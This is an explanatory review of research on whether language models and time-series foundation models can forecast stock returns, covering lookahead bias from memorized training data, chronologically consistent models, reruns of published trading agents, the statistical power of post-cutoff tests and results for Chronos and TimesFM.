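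Inputs can also leak future information, especially news. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tested a simple rule on 2026 data. The rule was to buy a stock for a day after a headline about good results and sell it short after one about bad results. It earned 0.32% a trade when Wang matched headlines to prices by calendar date and traded at that day's close, but 178 of the headlines came out after the close. When Wang used exact publication times and traded at the next opening, the rule lost 0.07% a trade.

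### What GPT-4o could recall

Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, which has a knowledge cutoff of October 2023, for economic and financial figures on particular dates. In the basic version, they supplied no data, so a correct answer had to come from memory. They also showed it each day's front-page headlines from *The Wall Street Journal* without the date and asked what the date was.

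| Task | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 closing level, average error | 0.6% | 16.9% |
| Direction of the index's daily move, share correct | 81% | 46% |
| Unemployment rate, average error in percentage points | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| Year of the headlines, share correct | 98% | 29% |
| Exact date of the headlines, share correct | 47% | 8% |

When the model also received the index's two previous closing levels, its average error after the cutoff fell to 0.64%, almost as low as before the cutoff. The index seldom moves far in a day, so repeating the last level also gives a small error, and the low average is not evidence of skill. The direction of the move is a better test, and the model predicted it correctly 54% of the time after the cutoff, compared with 81% before.

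Recall was less accurate for obscure companies. Over roughly the last ten years before the cutoff, the average error in recalled month-end share prices was 3% for the largest fifth of companies and 15% for the smallest fifth.

A correct forecast for 2015 could therefore reflect either analysis or recall, and Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that no one can tell which from the model's answers alone. Failing to find recall does not rule it out, because a different question might reveal it. However, *Large Language Models* (2024) argues that economists can manage this leakage by choosing their models and research designs carefully.

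### Instructions and hidden names

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use nothing from after 2010 and asked whether US economic growth had exceeded 2.5% in each quarter. With the restriction only in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), the model was right for 97.6% of quarters up to 2010 and 98.0% of later ones. When they repeated the restriction in the question itself, the model declined to answer for 38 of the 51 later quarters and was right on 69% of the rest. The second result doesn't establish that the model stopped using later data, because a model that had memorized the answers but did not output them would produce the same figures.

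Another remedy is to hide names and dates. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed company names, numbers, places and dates from the opening statements of earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors. GPT-4o still identified the company in 66% of calls by large companies and 31% of calls by small ones, and it identified Apple every time.

Masking works better on short texts. Given a single masked headline about one of the largest tenth of companies, the model identified the company 7.5% of the time, compared with 7.0% for always naming the company with the most headlines. Lopez-Lira and colleagues also cite earlier research in which masked headlines gave better forecasts than the originals, even for years before the cutoff. The model's general associations with a company apparently hurt the forecasts more than its memory of outcomes helped them.

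### Models trained only on dated text

A more thorough remedy is to train a model only on text from before the forecast period. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) builds a model for each year by taking the previous year's version and continuing its training on text from the new year. A researcher can then forecast 2010 with a model whose training text ends in 2009. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) checked the training cutoffs by prompting the models for the winners of US presidential elections. The version with a 1999 cutoff correctly named Bill Clinton for 1992 and got all five later elections wrong.

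Researchers can also use dated models to measure how much later knowledge inflates a backtest. *DatedGPT* (2026) compares portfolios built on forecasts from models with and without this knowledge. Later knowledge raised the Sharpe ratio from 3.20 to 3.65 for DatedGPT, and from 3.37 to 3.52 for a model called PIT-4B. A second version of PIT-4B gained more, from 0.86 to 1.46. ChronoGPT, which performed poorly throughout, showed no such gain.

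In the two strongest cases, later knowledge accounted for only a small part of the measured performance. Ratios above 3 without that knowledge are good evidence that language models can extract information about returns from text, but they do not measure what an investor would have kept after costs.

The weakness of dated models is that they are small. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) lists DatedGPT at 1.34 billion parameters and ChronoGPT at 1.55 billion, far smaller than the models most forecasters would want to use. Results from a small dated model can neither validate a backtest of a large undated model nor rule out skill in the larger model.

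Official cutoffs are also imprecise. The open model OLMo-2 has a stated cutoff of December 2023, but *Reading or Remembering?* found that its training text from the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee stops in November 2022. *FINCOSMOS* (2026) also notes that effective cutoffs can fall months before the official ones. When they do, a test that starts after the official date is still safe, but a comparison of scores before and after that date will treat some unseen months as part of the training data.

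### Published trading results, run again

Most published tests of trading agents (programs that ask a language model what to buy and sell) are short. Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, list one that covered three stocks for three months. They reran two agents, FinMem and FinAgent, on the six months from October 2022 for which FinMem's creators had reported success. FinMem's published Sharpe ratio for Tesla shares was 2.68, but the rerun gave 0.40 with GPT-4o and 0.93 with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Both rerun results still beat holding Tesla, which lost money.

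Over 2004–2024, FinMem's ratio for Tesla was 0.64, against 0.63 for holding the shares. For Netflix it was 0.29, against 0.62. The agents did worse when the researchers picked stocks at random instead of choosing famous winners. Across 91 random stocks, the average ratio was −0.25 for FinMem, 0.09 for FinAgent and 0.32 for holding the shares. Most of the twenty years came before GPT-4o's cutoff, so the agents did poorly despite any help from memorised data.

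*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) looked for the effect of memory by comparing two half-years, one in 2021 and one in 2024, in which the market rose by about the same amount. Only the second came after GPT-4o's training cutoff. The Sharpe ratios of five agents were 51% to 62% lower in the second period. Memory would produce such a decline, but a Sharpe ratio measured over six months has a standard error of about 1.4. The five agents also traded in the same market with the same underlying model, so their declines are closer to one noisy comparison than to five independent ones.

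When researchers altered the news, prices and indicators given to several LLM trading agents, one of them, FinMem, kept 82% of its predictions. They interpreted this as FinMem reciting from memory. But an agent that nearly always recommends buying would also keep most of its predictions, so the test shows that FinMem largely ignored its inputs, but not why.

Wang found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna could recall past stock returns, but none of the study's 91 simulated trading runs had a significant alpha, including those set in 2020 and 2022 with real company names. Without any data, the model's ranking of stocks by their 20-day returns in 2022 had a correlation of 0.69 with the true ranking. For periods after its cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, and the 95% interval included zero. What models could recall when asked directly apparently did not carry over into their trading decisions, or helped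 too little for a one-year test to detect.

### How long a clean test takes

The safest test uses only data from after the cutoff, but there is never much of it. As with backtests, the standard error of a Sharpe ratio over y years is about 1/√y, so

expected t-statistic ≈ true Sharpe ratio × √y

A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1, about twice the US market's long-run figure, has an expected t-statistic of 1 after one year and 2 after four. Even after four years, it would miss the usual threshold of 1.96 almost half the time. The last column of the table shows how long a test must run for a strategy to have an 80% chance of passing.

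| True Sharpe ratio | Expected t after one year | Years to an expected t of 2 | Years for an 80% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 16 | 31 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Pretrained models are replaced before enough unseen data accumulates to test them. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 has a training data cutoff of July 2025, and the later Haiku 5.5 has one of June 2026. By the time Haiku 4.5 has a year of results on unseen data, the newer model's training data covers nearly all of that year, so the newer model needs its own test period.

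Backtesting on older data that the model may have memorized does not solve the shortage of unseen data. Some researchers report a long backtest, then check it against a few months of data from after the training cutoff, arguing that similar accuracy in both periods rules out memorization. With 17 months of unseen data, however, the share of correct directional calls has a standard error of 12 percentage points. A model with no forecasting skill that scored 60% on the backtest through memorization could easily score 60% again by luck.

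The shortage of unseen data is less severe for strategies that make many small, fairly independent bets, because they can have high Sharpe ratios. As the table shows, a ratio of 3 needs less than a year of unseen data. A researcher can also test a fixed procedure, such as asking the newest available model the same question every day, and continue the same record as models change. The record then provides growing evidence about the procedure, though less about any one model. Neither approach helps much with forecasts of the whole market, where there is only one bet a month.

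### Current models on new data

Wang ran six models from four vendors through simulated trading in 2020, 2022 and January to November 2026. The models ranged from a small open one to mid-size commercial ones, so the test excluded the strongest systems. The mean alpha across all runs was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval of −4.7% to 0.1%. For a single run, alpha had a standard error of about 7.2% a year, so an agent with a true alpha of 3% would need about 23 years to reach an expected t-statistic of 2.

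Chance also affected comparisons between models. Two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed ended an average of 5.2 percentage points apart, compared with 8.7 points between the best and worst models of 2026.

The agents tended to buy stocks with favourable news, but that news was nearly useless for predicting the following week's return. When Wang removed the headlines in further runs with two of the models, returns changed by only −0.3 percentage points (95% interval −3.4 to 2.7).

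Dehkordi (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, found weak evidence of skill under stricter rules. He fixed the analysis in advance, hid the company names and used the test data, which covered January to July 2026, only once. He trained a language model on earlier news and used it to rank S&P 500 stocks each day. The average correlation between its rankings and later returns was 0.055 and 0.065 in two validation quarters, and fell to 0.020 (t-statistic 1.7) on the test data.

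That is some evidence of skill, though weak. If the correlation stayed at 0.020, about three more months of data would bring the t-statistic to 2. But no strategy that Dehkordi had specified in advance survived trading costs and the correction for multiple trials. Three commercial models interpreted the news well enough for their outputs to correlate with the overnight price move, at 0.074 to 0.077, but not with the move after the opening. The opening price already reflected the news.

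In a live test, the model cannot have memorized the outcome because it has not happened yet. In *Autonomous Market Intelligence* (2026), a language model with web search rated each of the roughly 1,000 largest US stocks every day from April 2025. Its top-ranked stocks earned a significant excess return, and trading costs would have taken less than a tenth of the gain. The stocks it ranked lowest did no worse than the market. One proposed explanation is that good news about a company is clear, while companies obscure bad news.

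This is the strongest evidence here that a language model can pick stocks, but it covers at most nine months, and the gain shrank quickly when the portfolio included more than the top few stocks. If the researchers chose the number of top stocks after seeing the results, selection bias would account for part of the gain.

Training on returns also appears to help. *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026) rewarded two models according to how well their forecasts matched actual returns. The larger, with 30 billion parameters, improved its score from 27.4 to 54.7, passing every leading commercial model in the comparison. Its lead was widest in the most recent period, where memory is least likely to help. However, the benchmark kept only cases in which the evidence available at the time pointed towards what later happened, and a forecaster cannot make that selection in advance.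 On all 412 candidate cases from the latest period, the larger model scored 35.2, still ahead of a simple momentum rule at 28.3. The smaller model scored 25.9, below the rule.

Other live tests are less encouraging. *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026) gave agents $10,000 each in simulated money and let them trade US shares hourly from November 2025. The agents could explain finance well but often struggled to trade profitably. In *AStockArena*, Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026) followed 13 models in the Chinese stock market and checked the reasons they gave. In 73% of cases where a model traded, its explanation had at least one fault, most often a lack of supporting evidence. A profit from such a trade is poor evidence that the model reasoned well. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) adds that live tests cannot be repeated, and that the same model can trade very differently from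 one run to the next.

### Models pretrained on other time series

Time-series foundation models test pretraining more directly, because both their inputs and their forecasts are numbers. *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (Rahimikia, Ni and Wang, 2025) applied them to daily excess returns on US stocks from 2001 to 2023, concentrating on Amazon's Chronos and Google's TimesFM. Chronos rescales a series, sorts its values into numbered bins and predicts the next bin much as a language model predicts the next word. TimesFM works on short stretches of consecutive values.

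They tested each model as downloaded ("zero-shot"), after further training on returns ("fine-tuned"), and after training the same design from scratch on returns alone. The benchmark was CatBoost, a boosted-tree program. Each forecast in the table used the stock's previous 512 daily returns. R² is measured against a forecast of zero. The Sharpe ratio is for buying the tenth of stocks with the highest forecasts and shorting the tenth with the lowest, with equal weights and no trading costs.

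| Model | R² | Direction correct | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | −0.03% | 51.2% | 6.39 |
| Chronos, zero-shot | −1.37% | 51.0% | 2.92 |
| Chronos, fine-tuned | −1.89% | 50.3% | −0.32 |
| Chronos, from scratch | −0.59% | 51.4% | 5.42 |
| TimesFM, zero-shot | −2.80% | 49.8% | −0.18 |
| TimesFM, fine-tuned | −146.79% | 50.0% | −0.73 |
| TimesFM, from scratch | −14.75% | 51.1% | 3.61 |

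The versions trained from scratch ranked stocks much better than the downloaded models, despite being far smaller. The downloaded models may also have had an unfair advantage, since their training data could overlap the test years. Fine-tuning failed with the developers' recommended settings, but other settings might have done better. Chronos also forecasts by random draws, and Rahimikia and colleagues averaged 20 of them. That average still has a twentieth of the variance of a single draw, which lowers R² without much effect on the underlying forecast.

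A small calculation shows why habits learned from electricity or traffic can be harmful. Suppose a model forecasts that the next value will be 30% of the latest one, both measured from a mean of zero. If neighbouring values have a correlation of ρ, then

R² = 2 × 0.3 × ρ − 0.3²

For a series like electricity demand, with a ρ of 0.9, this gives 45%. For daily returns, with a ρ of −0.02, it gives −10%, and the forecasts get the direction wrong slightly more than half the time. Demand stays predictable because households keep cooking dinner at the same hour even when others forecast it, whereas traders exploit patterns in returns until they disappear.

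The results with short inputs fit this explanation. Given only five days of returns, zero-shot Chronos had an R² of −47% and a Sharpe ratio of −3.99. A ratio that far below zero means that the rankings were informative but had the wrong sign. Rahimikia and colleagues suggest that the model predicted that recent moves would continue, whereas daily returns tend to reverse.

Some downloaded models did transfer. Toto, for example, reached a Sharpe ratio of 6.10, close to CatBoost's, with an R² of −111%. It ranked stocks well, but its forecasts were far too extreme, a fault that a calibration slope detects. *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (2026) reports that pretrained models did better on a different equity task, where only one model trained from scratch consistently reached the top group.

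More data helped as well. When Rahimikia and colleagues trained TimesFM from scratch on global returns plus series of company characteristics, its Sharpe ratio rose to 7.62, above CatBoost's. Replacing the characteristics with an equal amount of artificial data, made from random smooth curves, cycles and noise, brought similar gains. Non-financial patterns therefore do no harm as long as the model also learns from returns.

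An investor could not earn any of these Sharpe ratios. The portfolios trade every day, and every model in Rahimikia and colleagues' cost comparison lost money at the highest trading cost they considered, 0.4%. Much of the profit also came from small companies. When stocks were weighted by company size, the Sharpe ratio fell from 6.39 to 0.32 for CatBoost and from 5.42 to 1.04 for Chronos trained from scratch.

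The successful versions also learned from far more data than a short series contains. Their US training data grew to 131 million daily returns, and Rahimikia and colleagues chose daily data partly because monthly returns are too few for this kind of training. A forecaster of the whole market can use a model trained on individual stocks, but patterns that predict which stocks will do better than others may not predict whether the market will rise.
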